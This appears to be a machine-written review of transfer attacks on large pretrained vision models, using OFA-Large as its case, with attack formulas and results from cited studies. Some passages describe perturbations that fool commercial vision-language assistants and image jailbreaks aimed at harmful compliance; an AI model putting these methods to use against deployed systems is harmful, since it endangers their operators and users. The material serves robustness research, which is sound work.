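# Measuring how well large pretrained vision models resist transfer attacks

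## Transfer attacks and how OFA-Large classifies an image

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. People often cannot see the change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that models with different architectures or different training data often misclassify the same altered image. This makes transfer attacks possible, in which an attacker uses their own model to create an adversarial example, then sends it unchanged to a model whose internals they have never seen.

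The model that the attacker can inspect is the surrogate. The model under test, whose weights the attacker does not see, is the victim. (Some papers, such as *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* by Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), call the victim the "target model", a term unrelated to the "targeted" attacks described below.) A white-box attack is a harsher test and needs no surrogate, because the attacker uses the gradients of the model they want to fool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to withstand attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Its accuracy was 46% under a white-box attack and more than 64% under weaker black-box and transfer attacks. A model that resists transfer attacks well may therefore still fail once the attacker has its weights.

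Transfer attacks are harder to measure against vision foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad image data, often with text, and then adapted to many tasks. OFA-Large, from researchers at Alibaba, is one example. Researchers usually test transfer attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million labelled training images and 50,000 validation images.

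Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, and accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that it still classifies correctly. Papers on transfer mostly report an attack success rate (ASR) instead, which is the share of attacked images that count as successes for the attacker. Different papers divide by different sets of images, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret an ASR.

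### How an attacker makes the image

Take an image x with true label y, and a surrogate f. The attacker needs a loss L that grows as the surrogate loses confidence in the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The attack is then a search for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

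The constraint confines x′ to an "ε-ball" around the original, where ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value and ε is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by as many as 16 levels, and 8/255 by as many as 8. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all.

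Why should so little be enough? Goodfellow and colleagues gave an answer that starts from a linear model. If the model multiplies its n inputs by weights w and adds up the results, a perturbation η shifts the output by w·η. With each entry of η limited to ±ε, the attacker does best by matching the sign of every weight, and the output then moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The budget per pixel stays fixed while n can be very large: a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Many tiny changes, all pushing the same way, add up to a big one. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

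x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so a single step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the full budget.

One long step assumes that the gradient at the original image still points the right way 16 levels later, and often it does not. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many short steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each (I-FGSM):

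xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)))

Clip moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value and keeps it between 0 and 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the ball. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that I-FGSM with T steps of size ε/T can never leave the ball and so needs no clipping to stay within the budget, whereas PGD always needs it because it starts away from the original image and its step size can be chosen freely.

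For white-box attacks, this is close to the best that gradients can do. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Transfer is a different matter. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that plain iteration climbs greedily into whatever local maximum is nearest, and that such a maximum tends to be peculiar to the surrogate. The image "overfits" the model on which the attacker made it. Their remedy was to keep a running memory g of past gradients and to follow the sign of the memory:

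gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The decay factor μ sets how long earlier gradients keep influencing the update, and μ = 0 reduces the method to I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its ‖·‖₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, prevents a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the others.

The methods can change the same pixel differently. Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with a budget of 16 levels, so it must stay between 104 and 136, and a step of 1.6 levels. Its normalised gradient is +8 millionths at the first step and −3 millionths at the second, and μ = 1. I-FGSM raises the pixel to 121.6 and then returns it to 120. The momentum method raises it at both steps, because its accumulated gradient is +8 millionths and then 8 − 3 = +5 millionths, which is still positive. If PGD starts at a random value of 135 and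 the gradients have the same signs, the first step would take the pixel to 136.6, so PGD clips it to 136, and the second step lowers it to 134.4.

| Method | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 120 | 136 | (one step only) |
| I-FGSM | 120 | 121.6 | 120 |
| PGD | 135 | 136 (clipped from 136.6) | 134.4 |
| Momentum | 120 | 121.6 | 123.2 |

Momentum has a large effect on transfer. Dong and colleagues used Inception v3 as the surrogate and fooled it on 72.3% of images with FGSM and on 100% with I-FGSM. Against a ResNet-152 that was not used to make the images, FGSM did better than I-FGSM, with a success rate of 25.3% compared with 16.2%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its rate on the ResNet-152 to 35.6% while still fooling the surrogate on every image.

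Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran the three methods from a ResNet-50 surrogate on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255, and measured the share of adversarial examples that each victim misclassified. Against a vision transformer, a model that treats an image as a sequence of patches, FGSM scored 11.9%, I-FGSM 7.5% and momentum 14.5%. Only the attack method changed, yet the rate nearly doubled from I-FGSM to momentum. An ASR on its own therefore describes a victim poorly, because it depends just as much on the strength and design of the attack.

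Researchers now mostly use momentum as a base for other methods. They run their own attack on top of an optimization back-end, which combines a basic update rule with image augmentations such as random resizing, padding or shifting before computing each gradient. Wang, Ge and colleagues use momentum as the default back-end for most of the attacks in their benchmark, with ten steps of 1.6/255.

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and takes steps that reduce the loss for that class, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus. Kurakin and colleagues chose the class that the model thought least likely, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. A targeted attack has to make the model classify the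 dog as something like an airplane. Targeted attacks also take more work, and Wang, Ge and colleagues allow 300 steps for them.

### From pretrained model to ImageNet classifier

A ResNet trained on ImageNet outputs a score for each of 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Most vision foundation models don't produce class scores after pretraining, so researchers have to turn them into classifiers before attacking them as classifiers.

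Full fine-tuning is the most thorough way to adapt a pretrained model to ImageNet. The developer usually adds an output layer with one score per class, then continues training all the model's weights on the labelled ImageNet images.

Freezing the pretrained model and training only a linear head takes less compute. The frozen model turns an image into a feature vector z, and the head computes the class scores as Wz + b. Training adjusts only W and b. *DINOv2* (2023), a paper on an image encoder that learns without labels, uses this method for its main ImageNet test because it is simple and easy to reproduce. Fine-tuning the whole encoder added a little over two percentage points. The largest encoder in *DINOv3* (2025), the next generation, has 7 billion parameters, and according to *CanViT* (2026) it is the only one released with an ImageNet head. The *CanViT* team trained its own heads for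 five smaller encoders on precomputed, stored features. Two laboratories that both report on "DINOv3 ViT-L" may thus have tested the same encoder with different heads, which makes it harder to compare victim models.

Zero-shot matching uses no ImageNet labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Training pulls the vectors of a matching image and text together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify an image, the user puts each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into a phrase such as "A photo of a {label}." and encodes the phrases. CLIP predicts the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector.

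The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about level with the original ResNet-50. But the wording of the classes is part of the classifier. The bare class name "crane" could mean the bird or the machine, and ImageNet contains both. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points from the phrase alone and another 3.5 from averaging 80 different phrasings. Two testers who phrase the classes differently are therefore attacking slightly different classifiers, even if the weights are identical.

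### OFA-Large

OFA is fine-tuned, but without a new output layer. In *OFA* (short for "One For All"), Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) set out to build one model for captioning, answering questions about images, locating objects, generating images, classification and several text-only tasks. They gave every task the same form, in which the model reads an input and an instruction and writes a sequence of tokens.

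For classification, the input is an image of 480 × 480 pixels. The first three blocks of a ResNet-152, a convolutional network, reduce it to one feature vector for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 30 × 30 = 900 vectors. The instruction is "What does the image describe?", which the model splits into subword tokens and also turns into vectors. A transformer encoder of 12 layers processes the image and the text together. A decoder of another 12 layers then writes the class name piece by piece, and each new token depends on the encoder's output and on the tokens so far. The training loss adds up over the tokens of the correct answer:

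L = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, s)

Here x is the image, s the instruction and yᵢ the i-th token. The formula contains no row of 1,000 class scores. The model could in principle write any word, so its developers restrict it to the 1,000 class names.

*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses the public pretrained OFA to attack fine-tuned versions of it. The paper explains that users adapt an encoder-only model by replacing its last layer to suit the task, whereas an encoder-decoder such as OFA keeps the same structure and fine-tuning changes only its weights. This makes checkpoints easy to mix up. OFA's developers use the same instruction for captioning as for ImageNet, and only the fine-tuning determines whether the model answers with a sentence or a label. In an ImageNet test, "OFA-Large" ought to mean the checkpoint fine-tuned on ImageNet, and papers should state this.

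The Large model has 472 million parameters, making it the second largest of five sizes that range from 33 million to 930 million. Its developers initialized the transformer with weights from BART, a language model, then pretrained the whole model on about 20 million public image–text pairs, plus unpaired images and text. Some of the images came from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of the 1,000-class ImageNet set, and were used without their labels. The developers removed from the pretraining data any image that appears in the validation or test sets of the later tasks. They then fine-tuned the model on ImageNet for 32 epochs.

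The result is a top-1 accuracy of 85.6%, meaning that the model's first answer is right that often. It puts OFA-Large in the company of the large vision-only models of its day: in the comparison by Wang, Yang and colleagues, MAE-L/16 has 85.9%, BEiT-L/16 86.3% and a plain ViT-L/16 82.5%. It also means that OFA-Large gets about one image in seven wrong before anyone attacks it. (In most of the paper's tables, "OFA" with no size means the 930-million-parameter model, but the ImageNet figure belongs to Large.)

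OFA dates from 2022 and is no longer near the front of the field. In 2026, people who want a model to take an image and an instruction and answer in words use general multimodal assistants, such as the GPT and Gemini models. Those who only need good image features use self-supervised encoders like DINOv3 or image–text encoders in the line of CLIP. The owners of the leading assistants don't release the weights, so an outsider who wants to attack with gradients has to compute them on a surrogate model. OFA is still a convenient test case because its code and weights are public, so a researcher can run a transfer attack on it and then check the result against a white-box attack on the same model.

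Researchers interpret the published results on transfer attacks against large pretrained models in three ways. Some hold that these models share weaknesses, so an adversarial example made on one will often fool others, even when their tasks or designs are very different. Others think that transfer success is overestimated, and that an attacker who knew little about the victim would do much worse than the reported rates suggest. A third group objects that most published comparisons are unfair, because the attacks, surrogates, budgets and ways of counting success differ so much between papers, and sometimes within one, that the results can't be used to tell which model is more resistant.

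## The view that large pretrained models share weaknesses

The first argument for shared weaknesses is that few organisations train large vision models. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, pointed out that training at this scale takes hundreds of GPUs, so a few laboratories do it and almost everyone else downloads the result. In June 2023, a handful of CLIP models dominated the downloads for zero-shot classification on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The two main suppliers, OpenAI and the non-profit LAION, both used standard vision transformers. An attacker can therefore often guess which model a victim system uses, and if the guess is wrong, the real model is probably similar.

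In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to systems built on such models. A captioning or segmentation system that uses CLIP depends on what CLIP learned about images, so a perturbation that disrupts CLIP's features should harm the system whatever its task. In their review of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues likewise say that the shared image–text space of CLIP-style models makes transfer between them easier.

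Two models don't need to work the same way inside to share a weakness. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with a short proof. Suppose that a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of internal features and w holds the weights that turn it into an output. A second network has the same features multiplied by Q⁻¹, the inverse of some matrix Q, and its output weights are Qᵀw:

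f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

Two networks can have very different features yet produce the same outputs on every possible image, including altered ones. Any adversarial example for one then works equally well on the other. The outputs of real models match only approximately, and two models can agree on almost every photograph but disagree on altered ones. Overlapping data and designs make shared weaknesses plausible, but experiments are needed to show how far they extend.

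### From one family of models to another

Inkawhich and colleagues designed an attack that needs no class labels. It searches for an image x′ whose features point as far away as possible from those of the original image x:

minimise cos(f(x′), f(x)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Here f is the surrogate's image encoder and cos is cosine similarity. The attack takes 20 steps, with momentum and random resizing. It was originally designed to make a system reject ordinary images as unfamiliar, but moving the features this far usually changes the predicted class too.

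They first tested it among eight CLIP models on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where clean accuracy ranged from 86% to 94%. Adversarial images made on LAION's ViT-H/14 reduced the other models' average accuracy to 16.4%. Adding a second CLIP model as a surrogate lowered the average to 7.9%. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size, which barely affected the three CLIP models they checked.

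They then attacked two models outside the CLIP family, DINOv2 and SWAG. DINOv2 learns from images alone, and SWAG learns from the hashtags on social-media photographs. They kept both encoders frozen and added a linear head for Oxford Pets to each. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Surrogates | DINOv2 ViT-L | SWAG ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| A smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
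| A smaller SWAG | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP models and the smaller DINOv2 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIP models and the smaller SWAG | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Replacing the linear head with a nearest-neighbour classifier made little difference. The images made on CLIP still left DINOv2 at 41.0% and SWAG at 11.6%. The weakness therefore lies in the encoders and not in one kind of head. Inkawhich and colleagues were surprised that the attack transferred between models trained in such different ways. They suggested that the model families' features are partly aligned, and left the cause to future work.

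The results in the table don't fit a single weakness shared by all three families, though. SWAG did badly against every surrogate, while DINOv2 dropped below 5% only when a smaller DINOv2 was among the surrogates. Images made on DINOv2 brought SWAG down to 14.7%, but images made on SWAG left DINOv2 at 70.3%. If the two shared the same weaknesses, one would expect the attack to work about equally well in both directions.

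The results within the CLIP family also complicate the argument about suppliers. Adversarial images made on LAION's ViT-B/32 reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 3.6%, although OpenAI used different training data. LAION's own ConvNeXt-XXL, a convolutional network, was 64.5% accurate on the same images. In this comparison, a shared design mattered more than a shared maker, although the ConvNeXt is also much larger.

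### From one task to another

Hu and colleagues tested whether one altered image could disrupt systems that do different jobs. Their attack also lowers cosine similarity, but for every image patch in every layer of the encoder, so that it damages the whole picture and not just an overall summary of it. They used a budget of 8/255 and 250 steps, with one of two CLIP encoders as the surrogate: a ViT-B/16 or a ConvNeXt-L. The victims were more than 20 systems for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. Some of the results were:

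| Victim and measure | Unaltered images | ViT-B/16 surrogate | ConvNeXt-L surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN (ViT-B), segmentation, mIoU | 54.1 | 6.1 | 30.8 |
| ZSSeg-BL (ViT-B), segmentation, mIoU | 46.9 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Detic (ViT-B/16), detection, AP50 | 51.1 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| CapDec (ResNet-50×4), captioning, CIDEr | 92.4 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| LLaVA (ViT-L/14), captioning, CIDEr | 106.9 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
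| LLaVA (ViT-L/14), question answering, accuracy | 54.1 | 37.6 | 50.2 |

A higher score on any of these measures means the victim model performed better. The mIoU score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. AP50 measures detection accuracy, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The AP50 figures for Detic cover the classes in its training data. CIDEr measures how similar a caption is to captions that people wrote.

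The ConvNeXt surrogate did more damage than the ViT surrogate to two of the eight segmentation victims with a ViT-B encoder, and to all five detectors with a ViT-B/16. This is some of the best evidence available for shared weaknesses, because a matching architecture can't explain it. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the image–text pretraining that the encoders share.

They checked this by keeping the surrogate's architecture and changing its pretraining. CAT-Seg, a segmentation system, scored 46.2 on unaltered images from the COCO-Stuff dataset. Attacks made with a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B surrogate reduced this to 4.2, while attacks made with a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet reduced it only to 24.4. Pretraining clearly matters, but the victims all use CLIP, so the experiment shows that systems built on the same pretrained model share its weaknesses. It is little evidence about systems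 with no pretrained model in common. The threat model also allows the surrogate and the victim to share some components, which makes an attack easier.

Question answering held up best, with the two victim models keeping 67% of their normal accuracy on average under the ViT-B/16 attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that such systems can guess some answers from the wording of the question, without relying much on the image.

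In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the task from that of the encoder. They attacked 18 self-supervised vision transformers, again by pushing the features of the altered image away from those of the original. They first subtracted the average feature vector, because some models' features all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, which makes cosine similarities hard to interpret. For comparison, they also ran attacks using gradients from a particular task's output head.

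On the smallest DINOv2 model, the attack on patch features cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and segmentation from 81.4 to 11.6 mIoU. An attack designed for segmentation cut segmentation slightly further, to 9.2 mIoU, but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. So if several systems share a frozen encoder, an attacker who knows the encoder can disrupt them all with one image, without knowing what tasks they perform.

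When the encoder changed, however, attacks rarely transferred. Pulfer and colleagues tried every pairing of their 18 models and found no clear pattern in the few successes. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes trained with the same method, but not reliably so. This casts doubt on the view, because its premises hold unusually well for these models. All 18 are vision transformers with patches of 14 or 16 pixels, and all learned from ImageNet or, in DINOv2's case, from a larger collection that includes it.

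Their attack was fairly weak, however. It used one surrogate and 50 plain gradient steps, and they scaled the perturbations to an image quality of 40 decibels, a typical change of about 2.6 levels out of 255. Inkawhich and colleagues allowed up to 16 levels and used momentum and resizing, so the two papers' results may differ partly because one attack was much stronger.

Fine-tuning also reduced how well attacks transferred from a public model to its descendants, and the effect depended heavily on how much of the parent model the developer left unchanged. Pulfer and colleagues made adversarial images using the original DINOv2 and tested them on versions adapted to ImageNet. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with a frozen encoder and 10.4% after LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights alone. It was 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Two other encoders,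 MAE and MSN, reached 87.3% and 84.5% after full fine-tuning.

### More surrogates, more success

An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can use many surrogates at once. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compare this to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data and the victim as the unseen test case. Their attack minimises the average loss over T surrogates to try to make all of them output a chosen wrong class.

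They collected 64 image classifiers and picked random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The seven victims came from three families that weren't among the surrogates: Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. They took 100 images, a budget of 8/255 and five target classes, and counted successes as a share of all adversarial examples. The results roughly followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of surrogates:

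ASR = α log₂ T + C

C is the success rate with a single surrogate, since log₂ 1 = 0. It varies with the target class, the victim and the settings of the attack. The slope α is how much the success rate rises each time the ensemble doubles in size. Liu and colleagues report that, for a given target class, victims with the same architecture have the same α.

With invented values of C = 10% and α = 10 percentage points, the predicted success rate for eight surrogates, or three doublings, is 10 + 3 × 10 = 40%. For 64 surrogates it is 70%. The prediction reaches 100% at 512 surrogates and then exceeds it, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe the range before success levels off. Liu and colleagues reached this limit with untargeted attacks and had to lower the budget to 2/255 to see a straight line.

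The scaling law also depends on the update rule. When the attack simply averaged the surrogates' gradients and applied momentum, the gradients increasingly cancelled out, and with about 30 surrogates the attack stalled. The scaling law appeared only with methods that search for changes on which the surrogates agree. If all the models had the same obvious weak points, their gradients would probably reinforce each other from the start.

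For commercial models, Liu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP-type encoders and moved each image's features towards those of a picture of the target. They then asked the victim to describe the image. With GPT-4o as the victim, the success rates were:

| Budget | Cat | Bird | Ship | Deer | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 58% | 56% | 57% | 40% | 22% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 52% |

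The paper's headline figure of more than 90% on GPT-4o applies to three of the five targets, at the larger budget. It also relies on the more lenient of two scoring rules, which counts any description that mentions the target as a success.

Newer commercial models are still vulnerable, and fooling them doesn't require a large ensemble. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP surrogates and averaged a 77.1% success rate on ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two earlier attacks reached 36.2% and 44.0% with the same surrogates. The main change was to match the target in several of the surrogates' late layers instead of only the last.

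*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) extends the scaling result to universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. A larger pool of CLIP surrogates also helped with these attacks, including when the pattern was a visible patch. But not every attack of this kind transfers. Gupta and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which image jailbreaks, which are images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, failed to transfer between vision-language models.

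### A common weakness or a close match?

A success rate that rises with the number of surrogates has at least two possible explanations. Each new surrogate may help cancel the quirks of the others, leaving a perturbation that exploits a weakness common to all models, including the victim. Alternatively, adding surrogates may only raise the chance that one of them resembles this particular victim.

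A simple calculation shows why the curve can't settle the matter. Suppose that a randomly chosen surrogate has a probability p of resembling the victim closely enough for the attack to carry over, and that one such surrogate in the ensemble is sufficient. The chance of having at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 5%, the victims need have no weakness in common, and success still climbs steeply:

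| Surrogates (T) | Scaling law with C = 10%, α = 10 points | Chance of at least one close match, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 30% | 19% |
| 16 | 50% | 56% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

To guard against this, Liu and colleagues drew the surrogates at random and chose victims from other architectures. But the surrogate pool included ResNets and Wide ResNets, which are closely related to ResNeXt50, one of the victims. In one comparison, with "car" as the target, the attack succeeded on 79% of images against ResNeXt50, 65% against Swin-v2 and 58% against ConvNeXt. The surrogates and victims were also all trained on ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the independence their theorem assumes. They didn't measure how similar each surrogate was to each victim, or repeat the test without the most similar ones. Outsiders can't make these checks for GPT-4o, because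 OpenAI hasn't published its image encoder.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting point, then attacked one, three, five or seven of them together. The number of surrogates made no apparent difference to how well the attack worked on the remaining networks. This fits the idea of a close match, since adding surrogates may not help when each one is already nearly a copy of the victim. The evidence is limited, though, because the attack already worked almost as well on the unseen networks as on the surrogates, which left little room for improvement.

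Nie and colleagues measured similarity directly by running 1,000 images with captions through two CLIP surrogates and two open victims. They compared the models' layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of features arrange the same inputs. Some late layers were more alike across models than the final layers were, so their attack uses those late layers. Two victims are too few to show whether the attack succeeds more often when the models are more similar.

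The clearest control comes from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which changed only the image encoder in a question-answering system. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial images made on CLIP succeeded 35.0% of the time when the victim used CLIP, but at most 0.6% of the time when it used one of three encoders trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). Images made on one of these three, FARE, succeeded 13.8% of the time against FARE, 11.6% and 7.0% against the other two, and only 2.2% against CLIP. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports a similar pattern among image classifiers, where transfer was strongest when both surrogate and victim were adversarially trained. These results suggest that models do share weaknesses, but within groups that had similar training.

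Targeted attacks may also transfer because their perturbations resemble the target object. Liu and colleagues found that this resemblance grew as they added surrogate models. At a budget of 64/255, far above the usual limit, they could make out cat fur, tyres and antlers. If an attack adds a faint cat to an image, a model that mentions a cat is partly right, and different models may agree because they all recognise cats. This can't explain the untargeted results of Inkawhich, Hu, Pulfer and their respective colleagues, whose attacks only push features away from those of the original image.

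None of these experiments includes OFA-Large. The argument that models share weaknesses because they share origins applies to it only loosely, since it has convolutional input blocks, started from a language model's weights and was fully fine-tuned. Like many other models, it was trained on ImageNet pictures, but attacks rarely transferred among Pulfer and colleagues' 18 encoders, which suggests that common training images alone aren't enough to make attacks transfer.

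## The view that transfer success is overestimated

People who think published rates overestimate transfer object that researchers have tested attacks almost entirely between similar models. For years, researchers developed attacks on one convolutional network and tried them on others, as Dong and colleagues did with Inception v3 and ResNet-152. An image that fools one such network has a good chance of fooling another, because they process images in much the same way and learn from the same ImageNet photographs. An attacker facing an unknown system can't count on having a model that similar to it.

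### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Vision transformers gave researchers a way to test this. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, compared seven ImageNet classifiers: vision transformers, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets pretrained on a larger image collection. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both models classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack with a budget of about 16/255 and kept the highest of the three success rates. Some of the results were:

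| Surrogate | ResNet-152 as victim | ViT-L/16 as victim | BiT-152x4 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 18.8% | 24.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 40.1% | 89.1% | 27.4% |
| BiT-50x1 | 18.7% | 8.4% | 24.9% |

A researcher who tested attacks made with ResNet-50 only on ResNet-152 would report a success rate of nearly 87%. With the same surrogate, even the best of three attacks succeeded less than 19% of the time against the transformer.

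The BiT results show that a shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer. Images made on the smaller BiT model fooled the larger one only 24.9% of the time, slightly less often than images made on a transformer. The BiT images fooled ResNet-152 even less often, although BiT models are ResNets too. Training evidently also matters, so a tester can't tell from the architecture alone whether two models are similar.

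### Eighteen victims

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 victim models, seven of which also served as surrogates. The victims included convolutional networks, transformers, spiking networks, whose units send pulses instead of continuous values, and dynamic networks, which examine one region of an image after another until they are confident. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and were tested on 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven surrogates classified correctly.

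The table gives results for two of the surrogates and two of the attacks: plain PGD with 40 steps, and input diversity, which adds random resizing and padding. Each figure is the share of images that fooled the victim, out of those that had fooled the surrogate.

| Victim | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, input diversity | ViT-B/16, PGD | ViT-B/16, input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 49.04% | 85.40% | 11.40% | 38.80% |
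| Inception v3 | 12.18% | 43.54% | 7.82% | 31.80% |
| Swin-B | 2.86% | 8.78% | 14.02% | 53.36% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.02% | 2.88% | 36.36% | 78.60% |

The transfer success rate against ViT-L/16 ranges from 1.02% to 78.60%. The surrogate and the attack both differ between these extremes, but the surrogate accounts for most of the gap. With PGD as the attack, switching the surrogate from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 raises the rate from 1.02% to 36.36%. Keeping ResNet-50 and adding input diversity to PGD raises it only to 2.88%.

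This makes it risky to call any victim robust. ViT-L/16 looks like the most resistant of all 18 victims in the first column, but it is the second most vulnerable in the last, excluding the surrogate itself. Changing only the surrogate can even reverse the order of two victims. With the same images, budget and attack, including input diversity, DenseNet-121 looks about 30 times as vulnerable as ViT-L/16 when the surrogate is ResNet-50, but only half as vulnerable when it is ViT-B/16. A claim that a model resists transfer attacks therefore means little unless it names the surrogate.

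The ranking of the attacks also changes with the victim model. Yu and colleagues tested two methods that alter how gradients flow back through the surrogate. The skip gradient method gives more weight to the shortcuts between a network's layers, and LinBP ignores some of the network's nonlinear steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP does better against DenseNet-121 (92.88% compared with 84.62%), but the skip gradient method does better against ViT-L/16 (4.78% compared with 2.74%), where it has the highest success rate of the nine attacks run from ResNet-50. Some improvements that researchers reported on convolutional victims may therefore apply only to convolutional networks.

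### Three ways to score an attack on many models

Yu and colleagues proposed three protocols that each give an attack a single score across all 18 models. The first averages the models' outputs and counts an image as a success if the averaged prediction is wrong. The paper describes these outputs as logits (raw class scores) in one place and as probabilities in another. The second counts how many models an image fools. The third counts an image only if it fools all 18.

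| Surrogate and attack | Averaged model fooled | Models fooled, out of 18 | All 18 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |
| ResNet-50, LinBP | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| ResNet-50, skip gradient | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| ViT-B/16, PGD | 7.22% | 5.11 | 0.40% |
| ViT-B/16, input diversity | 36.62% | 9.40 | 5.56% |

The attack in the last row scores highest under the first and third protocols, but even these scores are low. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that earlier work overestimated transfer.

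The protocols can give different results because averaging takes account of confidence. Suppose three models each choose between two classes. Two give the correct class a probability of 45%, so the attack has fooled them, and the third gives it 95%. The average is about 62%, so the averaged model is still right although two of the models are wrong. This may be why LinBP fools more models than the skip gradient method but has a lower score on the averaged model.

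The count of models fooled appears to include the surrogate. For ViT-B/16 with input diversity, the rates for the individual models add up to about 9.4 only if the surrogate is included. The average image therefore fools about 8.4 of the 17 actual victims, or roughly half.

A low score under the third protocol is weak evidence of overestimation, because an image must fool all 17 victims to count as a success. If an attack fooled each victim 80% of the time, and its successes were independent, it would fool all 17 with only 0.8¹⁷, or 2.3%, of its images. Adding victims can lower the score but never raise it, even though an attacker usually wants to fool only one system.

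None of the 18 models was a vision-language model, a gap that Yu and colleagues acknowledge. OFA-Large, in which ResNet blocks feed into a transformer, doesn't fit neatly into any of their four groups.

### Smaller budgets

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 may overestimate transfer success, because the perturbation may spoil the image so much that many models misclassify it whether or not they share a weakness. It therefore recommends a budget of 4/255 for untargeted attacks.

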